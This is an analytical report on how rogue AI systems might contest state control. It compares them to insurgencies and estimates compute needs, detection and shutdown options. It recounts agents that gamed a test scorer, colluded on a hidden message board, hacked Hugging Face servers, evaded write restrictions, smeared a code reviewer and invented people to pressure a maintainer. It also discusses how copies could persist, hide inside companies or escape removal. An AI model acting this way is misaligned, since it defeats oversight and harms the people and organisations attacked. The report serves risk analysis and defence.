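| Outside sponsors | A foreign state sends money and weapons | A state or a gang provides compute | Up, but such sponsors are probably rarer |
| Hierarchy | Commanders direct fighters and impose discipline | Coordinators emerge, and other copies can take over | Unclear |
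| Desertion and informers | Members leave or talk | Copies refuse tasks or alert people | Up, on the evidence of one incident |
| Fatigue | Fighters tire, age and want to go home | Money or compute runs out | Persistence up |
| Leadership losses | Death or capture removes experience | A successor reads the stored records | Up if the records survive |
| Bargaining | Leaders accept concessions or an amnesty | No copy can clearly commit the others | Fewer settlements |

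These shifts do not combine into a single net figure. Several depend on compute, so a government that could cut off the compute would reverse those shifts together.

### Recruitment by copying

A trained model is a file of numbers, and anyone who can copy that file to suitable processors and load it has a second system with all the skills of the first. Human movements grow much more slowly. A Mamluk trained for ten to fifteen years. Metz argues that people become insurgents only when they have no other workable option or when romantic ideas about guerrillas inflate their hopes, and that many who join under that illusion and survive quit once they discover how dangerous and ineffective insurgency is. A copy of a model needs neither training nor persuasion, so compute and the money to pay for it limit growth instead.

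Copying also changes what counts as a defeat, because one surviving copy could rebuild the population, whereas a rebel army reduced to one fighter is finished. If police removed all but one of 100,000 copies, and the survivor and its successors doubled in number every 12 days, the pace implied by the opening months of Ånestrand's scenario, there would be 100,000 again in about 200 days. This calculation assumes that the police stop after the first removal. If they kept removing copies at a rate that would halve the population every 12 days without further copying, the number would hold steady. A slightly faster clean-up would eventually eliminate the copies, however skilled each one was.

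The survivor must also have the right files. Many agents run on a commercial model over the internet and hold only their instructions and notes, not the model's weights. Such an agent can copy its files in seconds, but the model's provider can close its account. A copy that has the weights but no notes keeps its skills but loses the passwords, contacts and plans it has acquired since training. METR found that crashes during the July intrusion returned agents to an earlier state of memory but did not erase their messages on the shared board, and some agents seem to have started backing up their notes there. Deleting a group's shared records might therefore set it back further than deleting most of its members.

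Most of Uganda's rebel groups failed while they had few members and few weapons. The first copy of an AI system is as skilled as the thousandth, so it would not share that weakness, but it could still lose its only server. We can't estimate how often that would happen from the record of past insurgencies.

### One flaw, many copies

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents in the July intrusion had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any of their hacking tasks, and they could have passed by submitting it. But they concluded from the paper describing the test that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer. OpenAI had never set up that check, yet hundreds of agents, about 95 per cent of them copies of a single research model, spent days trying to fool it. The attack on Hugging Face grew out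 of that effort.

A decoy that fools one copy of a rogue AI will probably fool many, and defenders who have the weights can test a decoy thousands of times before using it, which no army can do with a captured rebel. But someone has to keep a usable copy for testing. After the intrusion, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model, so METR's investigators could not question it.

Shared habits could also help defenders find copies. In *Signals in the Noise*, a study of how outsiders might detect uncontrolled AI, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) list "statistical fingerprinting" as a possible method and rate both its feasibility and its value as medium. Defenders would look for preferences that recur wherever a model runs, such as favourite web domains, quirks of language and a default cloud company.

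However, copies differ in their instructions and memories, and they can warn each other. In July one agent volunteered to trigger a crash to see whether the crash would restart the program the agent was attacking. It never reported back, and within minutes others were warning against repeating the test. When another agent predicted a wave of crashes from very little data, its peers soon showed that it was wrong. A trap may therefore work against many copies at the same time, but not a second time if any of them are left to describe it.

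Shared flaws can also hurt the defenders. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* contrasts the classic picture of one rogue superintelligence with a case in which all copies of a model go rogue at the same time. Rebels have to recruit person by person, but a hidden flaw in a widely used model could affect thousands of organisations in the same week. Investigators may also depend on that model. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although about 5 per cent of the attacking agents were copies of it. The model often adopted the attackers' point of view uncritically. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but could not rule them out.

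### Do copies work well together?

In laboratory games, identical reasoning helps copies of a model only when they need to do the same thing. *Do LLMs Beat Nash? (2026)* compares models' results in about 53,000 games with the Nash equilibrium, where no player could gain by changing strategy alone. Two copies did well when both benefited from choosing the same action, because the same reasoning led them to it. They did badly when they had to take different roles, like two people in a corridor who keep stepping to the same side. Success in pairs also did not carry over to teams. In pure coordination games, scores fell from 0.13 above the Nash benchmark for pairs to 0.12 below it for teams, though each team game ran only eight or nine times.

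*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models (2025)* shows how a team of copies can fail to coordinate. Groups of ten agents had to guess numbers that added up to a target, and learned only whether their total was too high or too low. If all ten respond to "too low" by adding one, the total jumps by ten and can overshoot. The solution is for one agent to adjust while the other nine repeat their guesses, but groups usually failed to divide the work this way and their totals swung back and forth.

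Knowing that a partner is a copy does not necessarily help agents coordinate. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents (2026)* tested agents that had to coordinate without first agreeing on a convention. They did worse when the prompt told them they were playing with an identical instance of themselves. Each tended to treat its own convention as the only natural one. But *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own? (2026)* finds that signals of similarity can make models more cooperative. The two results are compatible, since a copy may be willing to help without knowing which part to play.

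Unlike the groups of ten in the laboratory games, the agents in the July intrusion could talk to each other, and they divided their work. They appointed "owners" for shared files and used messages such as HOLD and VETO to stop each other from interfering. When the owner of one file disappeared, a teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and took over. The owner later came back and thanked it. The rules sometimes failed. One agent allowed only about 40 seconds for others to veto a risky proposal, and another agent's work was overwritten despite a HOLD. The contrast with the laboratory games suggests that a rogue group would depend heavily on its means of communication.

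collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes another case. In about 18,000 posts, agents shared answers and ways around their restrictions while looking up information on the web. Their developer had tried to stop them from writing to the internet at all. The investigators think this was probably a different group from the one that attacked Hugging Face.

Both groups apparently came from OpenAI, though, and may have learned to cooperate in training. OpenAI says it normally isolates its agents but lets some delegate work to one another, and one of its researchers told METR that this could explain the July agents' behaviour. Systems from another developer might cooperate less. All the agents also had roughly the same goal, to find a way to pass their tests. It is still unclear whether copies would stay united over a scarce resource, such as a server that only one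 of them could use.

### Leaders, deserters and informers

RAND found that insurgencies with a central command won more often than loose networks. The July agents fit neither type. Nobody appointed a leader, but one coordinator sent about 20 per cent of all assignments on 9 July. By 11 July its share fell to about 5 per cent as others took on the role. Agents also passed work on, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received tasks that started with this coordinator.

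The coordinator was a successor. It arrived about ten hours after another agent founded the board, and the founder gave it a dossier of everything learned so far. When a rebel commander dies, the group loses that commander's judgement, whereas an AI successor starts with the same abilities as its predecessor and needs only the records. Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), a personal account by one of the investigators, stresses that projects continued after the runs of the agents that began them had ended.

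There is also evidence that losing coordinators weakens the group. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at once, apparently because some outside process killed them, and by then all eleven of the attack's main coordinators were gone. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. The loss of coordinators may have contributed little to that fall, because many ordinary agents had also stopped and the agents had not found what they were looking for. By the next day a new coordinator was at work, and the remaining agents had obtained administrator credentials for the software server that hosted their board.

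Desertion was rare. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined the attack, and METR describes only one that refused entirely, because it considered the activity malicious. Some agents ran experiments to help the others, though doing so would probably ruin their own chances of passing. One promised to do so, tried to put it off for two hours and apparently gave in after another agent pressed it to keep its word. But an agent that had invented a way to report on the scorer after finishing its task removed its own mechanism minutes before the end because it thought the risk of failing was too high.

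A few informers were enough to expose a young rebel group in Uganda, but no agent informed on this attack, even though a single message from any of about 700 agents could have exposed it. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found three to six agents that considered alerting people, and none did. Some thought reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to do it. Developers could give agents a reporting channel and train them to use it. Training that worked on one copy would probably work on most, so a model could be a much safer recruit for rebels than a human or a much riskier one, depending on whether the training worked.

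Infiltration might be easier than recruiting informers. The board could not verify who had written a message, and on 13 July one agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action nobody wanted. The agents introduced cryptographic signatures in response, which prove that two messages have the same author, and at least 19 agents had adopted them by the end of the day. But a signature does not prove that its author is loyal, and at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking it. Police who found a board like this could post on it, much as Uruguay's security services infiltrated the Tupamaros.

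### Fatigue

RAND found that defeated insurgencies fade slowly as fighters drift away, but copies of an AI system have no equivalent to this. One practitioner told Bollinger and colleagues about an agent that had worked on a code-sharing site for 56 hours without a break and could presumably have gone on much longer. The equivalent limit for AI agents is their computing budget. The July agents could each use only a set amount of computing, and some became more willing to sacrifice themselves as it ran out.

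The state still depends on people. National Defense University's *Irregular Warfare Part Two* warns that AI-enabled influence operations can target soldiers' morale, their trust in their leaders and the public's willingness to support military action. A rogue system that did this would wear down its opponent without tiring itself. This advantage applies mainly to systems with a lasting goal, because an agent whose only goal is to finish a task may stop when the task ends, long before a human with a grievance would.

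### Support, shelter and sponsors

Metz warns states against assuming that every insurgency is an armed struggle for public support, as Mao's was. The assumption would be even less accurate for AI systems. A copy can persist without sympathisers if the owners of its servers do not look closely, which is how the Conficker worm lasted for years. AI systems would not need public support to paralyse a port either. They would need some support to displace a government, because officials and soldiers would have to carry out their instructions. Human rebels start with relatives and neighbours who may be willing to do so.

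The sanctuaries that human rebels use have two counterparts for rogue AI systems. One is a country whose authorities ignore foreign requests to shut down a server. The other is inside an AI company, which has no close parallel among insurgencies because the shelter belongs to the opponent. Cotra's main concern is a hidden group of agents there, which could recruit newer models and compromise the company's monitoring, all on compute the company pays for. She wrote in August 2026 that leading agents would probably be able to establish such a deployment within six months. METR had found in the spring that agents could start small ones but could not keep them going against a determined search.

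Lasting support from a foreign state was among the strongest predictors of rebel victory in RAND's data. A rogue AI system is less likely to have such a sponsor, partly by definition, because a system that a state can direct or recall is that state's weapon rather than a rogue. A sponsor would have to supply compute to a system it didn't control, and would have reason to fear that the system would turn on it. A criminal gang might still rent servers to a rogue system in exchange for stolen data. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, note that armed groups already make such exchanges without sharing an ideology.

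A sponsor's withdrawal might also have less effect on an AI system. Human rebels usually lost once a foreign backer had pulled out, but an AI system could continue if it had already used the sponsor's servers to earn money and spread elsewhere.

### Bodies, legitimacy and local knowledge

Human rebels can hold a road with rifles, but an AI system cannot guard a building or repair a generator unless it controls a suitable machine. Kempkey and colleagues observe that current agents cannot overcome strong physical security on their own or place a device inside a protected site. A rogue system depends on hardware, electricity and network connections that belong to someone else, and it can seldom stop the owner from entering the site.

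The July agents showed how complete this dependence can be. When Hugging Face revoked their access, one agent that had lost its password decided to wait. Another thought the error message meant the service was overloaded and planned to try again once it recovered. More capable systems would presumably have arranged alternatives, but other people or organizations would have owned those too.

Human helpers could do physical work for a rogue AI system and supply bank accounts and identity documents, but police could arrest them or persuade them to talk, as they can with human rebels. Kempkey and colleagues point out that every conversation between a terrorist and a human mentor risks exposure, and that an AI adviser removes this risk. A rogue system could similarly limit its exposure by dealing with each helper separately. An informer could then reveal only their own exchanges with it, though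 even those might lead police to a server or a payment.

It is unclear whether agents would seek such help. In July, one agent found a stranger's email credentials and considered writing to a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset. It asked the board for consent, but another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first complied. Both agents were already using a hacked server. But in the incident at the UK AI Security Institute that month, an agent invented several people to pressure a software maintainer.

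Rebels usually know who in a district is related to whom and which official takes bribes. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* argues that an AI that could routinely break into phones would have constant insight into its opponents' plans. That would be a great advantage, but having access to information doesn't guarantee understanding it. The July agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, and some searched there for machinery connected to their own test but found none.

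An AI system starts with far fewer disadvantages if an institution has deliberately installed it. Bollinger and colleagues imagine a defence ministry that gives an AI logistics system access to its procurement, transport and budgets. Within six months, the ministry can hardly override the system without disrupting operations. The system already has local knowledge, and staff obey it because it is official. If the ministry then lost the ability to stop it, the system would have skipped the early stage at which most rebel groups fail. The Mamluks, slave soldiers who took power from the rulers they served, would be a better comparison than an insurgency.

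### Rogue AI in someone else's war

A government at war might give a rogue AI compute, authority and protection without intending to sponsor it. Kempkey and colleagues examine this possibility in non-great-power conflict, their term for all wars except those between great powers, including civil and proxy wars. In 2024 there were 61 active conflicts involving a state, the most since records began in 1946.

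Wars between governments and human rebels could make loss of control over AI more likely or more harmful in three ways. Governments under pressure may deploy AI systems before testing them properly. Where fighting has killed or driven out officials, AI may take over intelligence and administrative work, with more access and fewer people to supervise it. If a system does go wrong, nobody may have the undisputed jurisdiction, physical access and security needed to inspect it or switch it off.

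A rogue system running in a military command centre would have something close to a sanctuary. The army protects its command centres from attack, so it might also protect a system it no longer controlled, at least until it realised what had happened. The army's enemies would have a motive to destroy the site but might be unable to reach it. This would concentrate the risk in weak states, where human insurgents also do best, provided that those states had access to capable AI.

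Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their study and attach no probabilities to it. They also give reasons to doubt it. Commanders may become more cautious in wartime, because an unpredictable weapon can lose them a battle. AI could strengthen a failing administration if it helps officials instead of replacing them, and satellite images and public data may make activity in war zones easier to see. The argument is strongest on the difficulty of shutting down an AI system in disputed territory, which doesn't depend on how reckless commanders are. War is therefore a reason to raise the estimate for particular countries, but it isn't yet clear by how much.

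### Bargaining

Some insurgencies end in a compromise. Such deals work when leaders can get their followers to comply and each side can check that the other has complied. A rogue AI system would have trouble meeting either condition. One copy's promise does not bind another that has different instructions or has lost contact. Even if every known copy shut down, the government could not be sure that no hidden copy remained, and a hidden copy could restore the rest.

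It is also unclear what a government would offer. Amnesty means little to a system that cannot go to prison. Compute or permission to keep running might appeal to it, but either would strengthen an opponent that the government could not supervise. A few of the July agents did trade favours, such as offering to watch over each other's files, so agents can make simple exchanges, but these are far from a peace agreement.

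Forecasters should therefore expect fewer negotiated settlements than in recent civil wars. This does not make a clear victory for either side more likely, because a government that can neither remove the copies nor bargain with them may put up with them, as people have with computer worms, as long as they do limited damage.

### What investigators make of the analogy

Bollinger and colleagues also asked specialists whether methods for tracking human opponents would work on rogue AI. They interviewed 14 people from fields such as cybersecurity, AI safety and open-source intelligence, which is the analysis of publicly available information. The most consistent finding was that interviewees were sceptical about applying the human frameworks directly.

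One experienced investigator called the analogy "more restrictive than helpful". Human groups have limited money, fear prosecution and operate in a political setting. When analysts discover a new group with Russian backing, they already know a good deal about its likely aims. The investigator described a rogue AI agent as "a decontextualised threat" and compared it to an alien invasion. Bollinger and colleagues think this description applies best to a system that has escaped. An AI system installed in a ministry has a known purpose, permissions and chain of command, all of which investigators can study.

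Two other practitioners thought the analogy was usable with care. One, who investigates human rights abuses, said analysts should state which assumptions they are borrowing and which they are setting aside. This investigator found parts of the Diamond Model useful. The model describes an attack by its adversary, capability, infrastructure and victim, and analysts can fill in the capability and infrastructure without knowing what the adversary wants. The investigator had more doubts about the Cyber Kill Chain, which divides an attack into a fixed sequence of phases, because an AI system's actions might be too scattered to fit. The second practitioner wanted to adapt existing techniques to how AI systems actually behave.

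The study came out on 23 June 2026, less than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and had no confirmed rogue system to examine. Its claim that an AI agent has no associates or communications network to trace already needs revision, because the July agents left a large archive of messages containing names, assignments and arguments. Methods for mapping human networks may therefore work better on AI agents than the sceptics expected, at least for agents that don't try to hide from people.

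The intent behind an AI system's actions can also be hard to identify. Several interviewees discussed an agent that had been instructed to get its code accepted and, when a human reviewer rejected it, tried to damage the reviewer's reputation. An analyst might read those actions as a personal grudge or a hired smear campaign. Investigators of a human attack mainly ask who was responsible, but in a case like this they would first have to establish whether they were looking at a rogue system, a person using AI, an ordinary malfunction or a publicity stunt.

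## Could states find and shut down rogue AI systems?

A rogue AI system loses most of its advantages over human rebels if a government can find the processors it runs on and switch them off. A large population of escaped systems would be hard to hide, because it would need thousands of processors and probably hundreds of millions of dollars a year. But a single copy needs so little hardware and money that governments might never find every copy.

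### What one copy needs

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is a convenient example because anyone can download its weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. It finished just behind the leading closed models of the time on many benchmarks, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. It has 2.8 trillion weights, and SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* shows that Moonshot stores most of them in four bits each, so the model takes up at least 1.4 terabytes. Nvidia's H100 processor, which analysts use as a yardstick, has 80 gigabytes of memory. Holding the model therefore takes 18 H100s, and running it takes a few more. Moonshot recommends 64 or more linked processors.

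The running costs can be estimated from OpenAI's. The research group Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), estimates that OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025 supported the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s. That is about 1.1 kilowatts each. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, which works out at about $1.70 per processor per hour, and says that prices have since risen by about 30 per cent. At a round $2 an hour, one copy on 64 processors would need:

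| Resource | Rough amount |
|---|---|
| Electricity | 70 kilowatts, as much as 55 American homes |
| Money | $3,000 a day, or $1.1 million a year |
| Network access | About three hours to receive the files at one gigabit per second, and far less capacity after that |

A small company could afford this, and no grid operator would notice the load. But a system without an owner has to get the $3,000 every day, and a host that doesn't get paid will cut it off.

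These limits are also loosening. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that pace, an annual bill of $1.1 million would fall below $90,000 for the same work one year later. Money may therefore be a real obstacle for a system in 2026 but a minor one for a system of the same ability in 2028.

### How many agents a stock of processors could run

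One loaded copy of a model can run many agents at once, just as one cluster answers many users' questions. Estimates of how many vary widely. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* starts from the roughly 480,000 H100-equivalents that OpenAI used to run its models in 2025, and estimates that they produced about 19 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. If a person thinks through about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, that equals the output of 80 million people. If the comparison instead uses the 100,000 to 1 million tokens that GPT-5 needs for a software task that takes a person an hour, it equals the output of 2.4 to 24 million people. Epoch AI's median estimate is 7 million workers, or about 15 per H100-equivalent, with a range from 400,000 to 300 million.

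In October 2026 Epoch AI instead used memory supply to estimate that all the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on leading models. If the world's stock of processors triples in both 2026 and 2027, as it did in 2025, that comes to only 0.2 to 1 agent per H100-equivalent. An agent that works for days has to keep a long record of its work in memory, which probably explains part of the gap.

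The table uses the whole range, from 0.2 to 15 agents per processor:

| Processors (H100-equivalents) | Separate copies, on 64 processors each | Agents running at once |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 13 to 960 |
| 20,000 (0.1% of all those sold by the end of 2025) | 310 | 4,000 to 300,000 |
| 1.74 million (OpenAI, end of 2025) | 27,000 | 350,000 to 26 million |
| 20 million (all those sold by the end of 2025) | 310,000 | 4 million to 300 million |

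These figures can also be used to check Ånestrand's scenario, which had 100,000 rogue copies running by November 2026. If many agents shared each loaded model, the copies would need between 6,700 and 500,000 processors and cost about $120 million to $9 billion a year. If each copy had its own cluster of 64, they would need 6.4 million processors, slightly more than the five leading AI developers used in total at the end of 2025. A smaller model would need far fewer. Epoch AI thinks the same memory could run billions of agents on efficient open models, though they would be less capable.

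### Who holds the hardware

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter of the world's total, equivalent to 5 million H100 chips (Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*).

A rogue population on 20,000 processors would have about one eighty-seventh as many as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Its annual bill of $350 million would equal a little over three days of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That spending came to nearly $10 billion for the quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

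Governments are in a weaker position than the companies. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, write in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that the US national security establishment has little ability to use the most powerful models for many of its needs, partly because it lacks the computing infrastructure. A state's power over compute therefore comes mainly from its authority over companies. The US government can give orders to the five firms that own most of the world's processors, but a country whose port systems run on foreign servers may have to ask another government for help. Two states facing the same rogue system could therefore have very different chances of stopping it.

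### Can anyone remove every copy?

A 2024 debate on an AI safety forum set out the main arguments. It began with *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (Segerie, 2024), which argued that an AI system able to fund itself and adapt to avoid shutdown would be "unkillable". If an agent can steadily earn more than its processors cost, each copy can pay for another until something else limits growth. The system needs to survive in only one place to spread again, and shutting down the internet for long enough to stop it would starve cities. Segerie gave a 60 per cent chance that a fully adaptable system would set off a gradual, irreversible loss of control, but thought people might be able to stop the clumsier early versions.

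Another participant argued more narrowly that systems of about human ability would be hard to eliminate completely, even if the whole world tried. AI processors are scattered across many countries, and some governments might keep their rules loose to attract business. A system divided into dozens or hundreds of cells could lose most of them and survive, as hacker networks and insurgencies have.

Critics replied that a system becomes easier to detect as it grows, because the more work it does, the more traces it leaves. Police can't prevent all online crime, but they can make it much harder to spend the proceeds on compute. A reply to Segerie added that escaped systems would live at the fringes of society and have to fight off constant attempts to remove them. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve as fast as the leading companies' models with far less hardware. This critic was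 more worried about the millions of AI systems that people will deliberately use for sensitive tasks. The critic also argued that researchers first tested for autonomous replication because it was easy to measure and roughly tracked other dangers, and only later treated it as a danger in its own right.

The two sides disagreed less than this suggests. The participant who defended the narrower claim did not expect rogue systems to get even 5 per cent of the world's processors, and thought their position would worsen as companies took more care over newer hardware. This participant also accepted that the skills needed to survive do not by themselves create a risk of takeover, or even of significant damage. Another reply in the debate over Segerie's post granted that human defences would slow replication "a lot", but pointed out that a system whose only goal is to copy itself needs only to cover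 its costs and doesn't have to compete with anyone.

A rogue AI system can be defeated and still survive, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a system runs at *n* sites, and a government campaign finds each of them with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance of finding them all is *q*ⁿ. If *q* is 95 per cent, the campaign has a 60 per cent chance of clearing ten sites but only a 0.6 per cent chance of clearing a hundred, though it would still remove about 95 of the hundred. Copies of a model share flaws, so the sites are not really independent, and the chance of finding them all is probably higher than the formula implies.

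If a rogue system ran on an open model, the authorities could not aim to delete every copy of the weights, because lawful users would have the same file. They would instead have to stop the rogue system from running and destroy its own records.

The critics' argument about hardware counts most heavily against displacement, because replacing a government would take a great deal of work in many places at once. It counts less against contest, because a few hundred skilled agents might be enough to keep harbour staff locked out of their own software. About 1,200 agents took part in the July 2026 intrusion at OpenAI, and by the estimates above, a group that size could run on 80 to 6,000 processors. The critics could reasonably reply that attacking a port would give investigators something to trace, which a system that only pays its bills would not.

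Escaped systems could also make it harder to slow AI development. Governments can inspect companies, which have offices and employees, but not a system they can't find. One participant guessed that if powerful AI systems had escaped, a serious attempt at a slowdown would be 20 per cent less likely to work.

### Tracing compute and cutting it off

Somani and colleagues recommend that governments keep track of compute resources. Epoch AI's public dataset, *AI Chip Owners*, gives a rough idea of how well this could work. It follows processors from the manufacturers' sales to the companies that buy them, but it leaves out smuggled ones, assigns a significant minority to "other" owners and doesn't record where the hardware is. With a record like this, governments might notice that 500,000 processors had gone missing, but they could not detect the misuse of 64, which is about 0.0003 per cent of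 the number sold by the end of 2025.

Cloud companies are better placed than governments to notice a small rogue system because they have customers' payment details and can see how much computing power each customer uses. Laws could require them to verify customers' identities and report suspicious use. Lawful customers would lose some privacy, and the rules would probably burden small providers most. The rules would also do little about a rogue system hidden inside an AI company.

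Once investigators have found a site, they can disconnect it or cut its power. This is the least destructive way to stop a system by force, but it also stops everything else at the site. One of xAI's data centres in Memphis holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents, all of which Anthropic has agreed to rent. Cutting the power there to stop a system running on 64 processors would idle nearly 4,700 times as many. An owner who can identify the right machines could switch off only those, so the owner's cooperation limits the harm more than any emergency legal power.

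To shut down a system with sites in several countries, all of those countries must act at about the same time, or the remaining sites can restore the others. Governments may not agree on what they are facing, because Smith and colleagues found that the response depends on whom officials blame. Delay also gives the system time to spread. If the number of copies doubled every 12 days, as in the early months of Ånestrand's scenario, and the system went unnoticed for 72 days, as the false police tip did, one copy would have become 64.

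Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. They consider ordinary security tools, such as firewalls and malware detection, essential but possibly insufficient. They want governments and developers to agree in advance on what counts as evidence of loss of control, and developers to rehearse how they would escalate an alarm. They also recommend that governments consider mandatory incident reporting and protect whistleblowers at AI companies. These measures could shorten the time between the first sign of trouble and the first attempt at removal, which would limit how many sites investigators have to find, but they would not locate hidden servers.

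### Last resorts

If a rogue AI system spread around the world and threatened the survival of the US government or of humanity, officials might consider measures that would otherwise be unthinkable. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper (Vermeer, 2025), examines three kinds: electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions, an internet shutdown, and AI tools that attack the rogue system. Vermeer chose them because they could have global reach and the United States might be able to use them alone and at short notice.

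| Measure | Intended effect | Why it might fail | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space | A pulse damages electronics and power grids below | Buildings shield the equipment inside them | Loss of power and communications, and a risk of nuclear retaliation |
| Halting internet routing | Networks can no longer find paths to one another | Many of the main carriers are outside the United States, and an AI might find other paths | Disruption to finance, public safety, industry and the armed forces |
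| Shutting down the domain name system | Computers can no longer look up the numerical addresses behind website names | Stored addresses last for about a day, and an AI may not need names at all | Most people lose access to websites and online services |
| Disconnecting exchanges and undersea cables | Less capacity for copies to spread and coordinate | There are too many connections to cut them all | Some regions may lose contact with the rest of the world |
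| "Digital vermin" | Self-copying programs use up the processors the AI needs | The AI may remove them | Lawful users lose computing power, perhaps permanently |
| Hunter/killer AI | An AI system finds the rogue and deletes it | It may be too constrained to win | It could itself escape control |

The main objections to using nuclear electromagnetic pulses against a rogue AI are physical. A single explosion could affect more than a million square kilometres, but the field would be close to its peak over only about 100,000. Covering the mainland United States at that strength would therefore take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, with pauses to let the atmosphere recover. Even then, a windowless building with metal siding would cut the field inside to a tenth, and large data centres may be similarly well shielded. The attack could easily harm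 the people fighting the AI more than the AI itself, and other nuclear powers could not quickly distinguish it from a first strike.

An internet shutdown is less destructive and can slow a rogue system's spread, but it doesn't remove the system from any machine. People would still have to do that, and organise the work without the internet. Physically disconnecting the internet would involve thousands of workers at hundreds of sites around the world. Vermeer considers the domain name system the more tractable target, since nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers are based in the United States. But domain names exist mainly for human convenience, so losing them might hurt people more than it would hurt an AI.

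Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI system that has spread worldwide, which makes prevention and advance planning more important. If governments agree on procedures in advance, they could carry out many local shutdowns instead of a single global one. He also thinks that when officials know which area to target, cutting power to a region or a cluster of data centres would probably be better than using an electromagnetic pulse.

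The extreme measures hardly matter for forecasts of a contest. No government would set off nuclear weapons in space, or cut off its own banks and hospitals, to win back control of its ports. A rogue system could hold something valuable for months without doing nearly enough harm to justify such measures. They might affect the chance of displacement, because a government facing it has less to lose, but by then the government might no longer be able to carry them out.

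### Does defensive AI change the balance?

Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than his other options, though still highly speculative. Their main advantage is hardware, because a rogue system has to find compute on machines whose owners are trying to remove it, while a hunter/killer AI could use whole data centres. One per cent of the compute the five leading developers used at the end of 2025 would be about 61,000 H100-equivalents, three times the 20,000 in the table above.

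Even with superior hardware, defenders would still have to get into other people's computers. A hunter/killer AI would need either the owners' consent or permission to break in, and breaking into machines in another country could look like an attack by the government that sent it. Vermeer also suggests that this tool may need as much independence as the rogue AI to defeat it, and that people may be unable to control a tool with that much independence.

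AI can also help defenders in less risky ways, by finding and fixing flaws before an attacker uses them and by watching networks for signs of intrusion. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a more optimistic RAND paper, which argues that practical safeguards could protect critical infrastructure even against a superintelligence. If that is right, governments would not need to find every copy of a rogue AI, because the remaining copies could do little harm. The same safeguards would also work against a hostile state or a criminal with a powerful model. But utilities have to install them before an attack, and many run equipment that is decades old.

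On the opposite view, a single powerful system might be impossible to shut down once it had escaped. Even the critic who dismissed the threat from escaped systems of roughly human ability accepted that superintelligent ones could evade removal and keep pace with the companies. Generous and colleagues add that a powerful rogue AI might be impossible to deter or threaten, leaving governments with almost no option but physical removal. If the escaped system were much more capable than anything the defenders had, the defenders' lead in hardware might not help, because the system could take over some of that hardware or persuade people to leave it alone.

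The outcome therefore depends on the gap in ability between the two sides' AI systems. An escaped copy of an open model would face defenders with better models and far more compute. An escaped copy of a company's best unreleased model would at first match the defenders' best model, but would probably fall behind as the company trained a successor, unless it could improve itself on the little hardware it had. Defenders could also lose their advantage by shutting down their own systems. In one exercise based on the *AI 2027* scenario, players responded to a rogue AI by shutting down AI systems internationally. This took a few months, and by the end a very capable system was hiding on a few computers, while the players had switched off every AI that might have been able to compete with it.

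## How can the evidence be combined into an estimate?

A rogue AI system can contest a state's control only if it has first escaped and persisted. The probability of a contest is therefore a product of three terms:

P(contest) = P(escape) × P(persistence | escape) × P(contest | persistence)

The vertical bar means "given". All three terms must cover the same period, such as the next ten years, and the last must refer to a specific state. The escape can happen anywhere, because copies can cross borders. A forecast of displacement needs a fourth term, the chance that systems contesting a state's control go on to replace that state.

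### Two estimates from one formula

These two sets of inputs are invented, and both apply to the same country and period:

| Term | Sceptical forecaster | Worried forecaster | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape | 50% | 95% | 1.9 |
| Persistence given escape | 5% | 60% | 12 |
| Contest given persistence | 1% | 30% | 30 |
| Product | 0.025% | 17% | 684 |

Even if the two forecasters agreed on how likely AI systems are to escape, their estimates would still differ by a factor of 360. They disagree mainly about whether anyone can remove escaped systems, and whether the remaining systems could deny a government something it needs.

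Sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time to measure how much each affects the result. Suppose a third forecaster gives 80 per cent for escape, 20 per cent for persistence and 5 per cent for contest, which multiply to 0.8 per cent. Moving escape from the sceptic's figure to the worried forecaster's raises the result only from 0.5 to 0.95 per cent. Doing the same with persistence raises it from 0.2 to 2.4 per cent, and with contest from 0.16 to 4.8 per cent. Research on persistence and contest would therefore narrow the estimate most.

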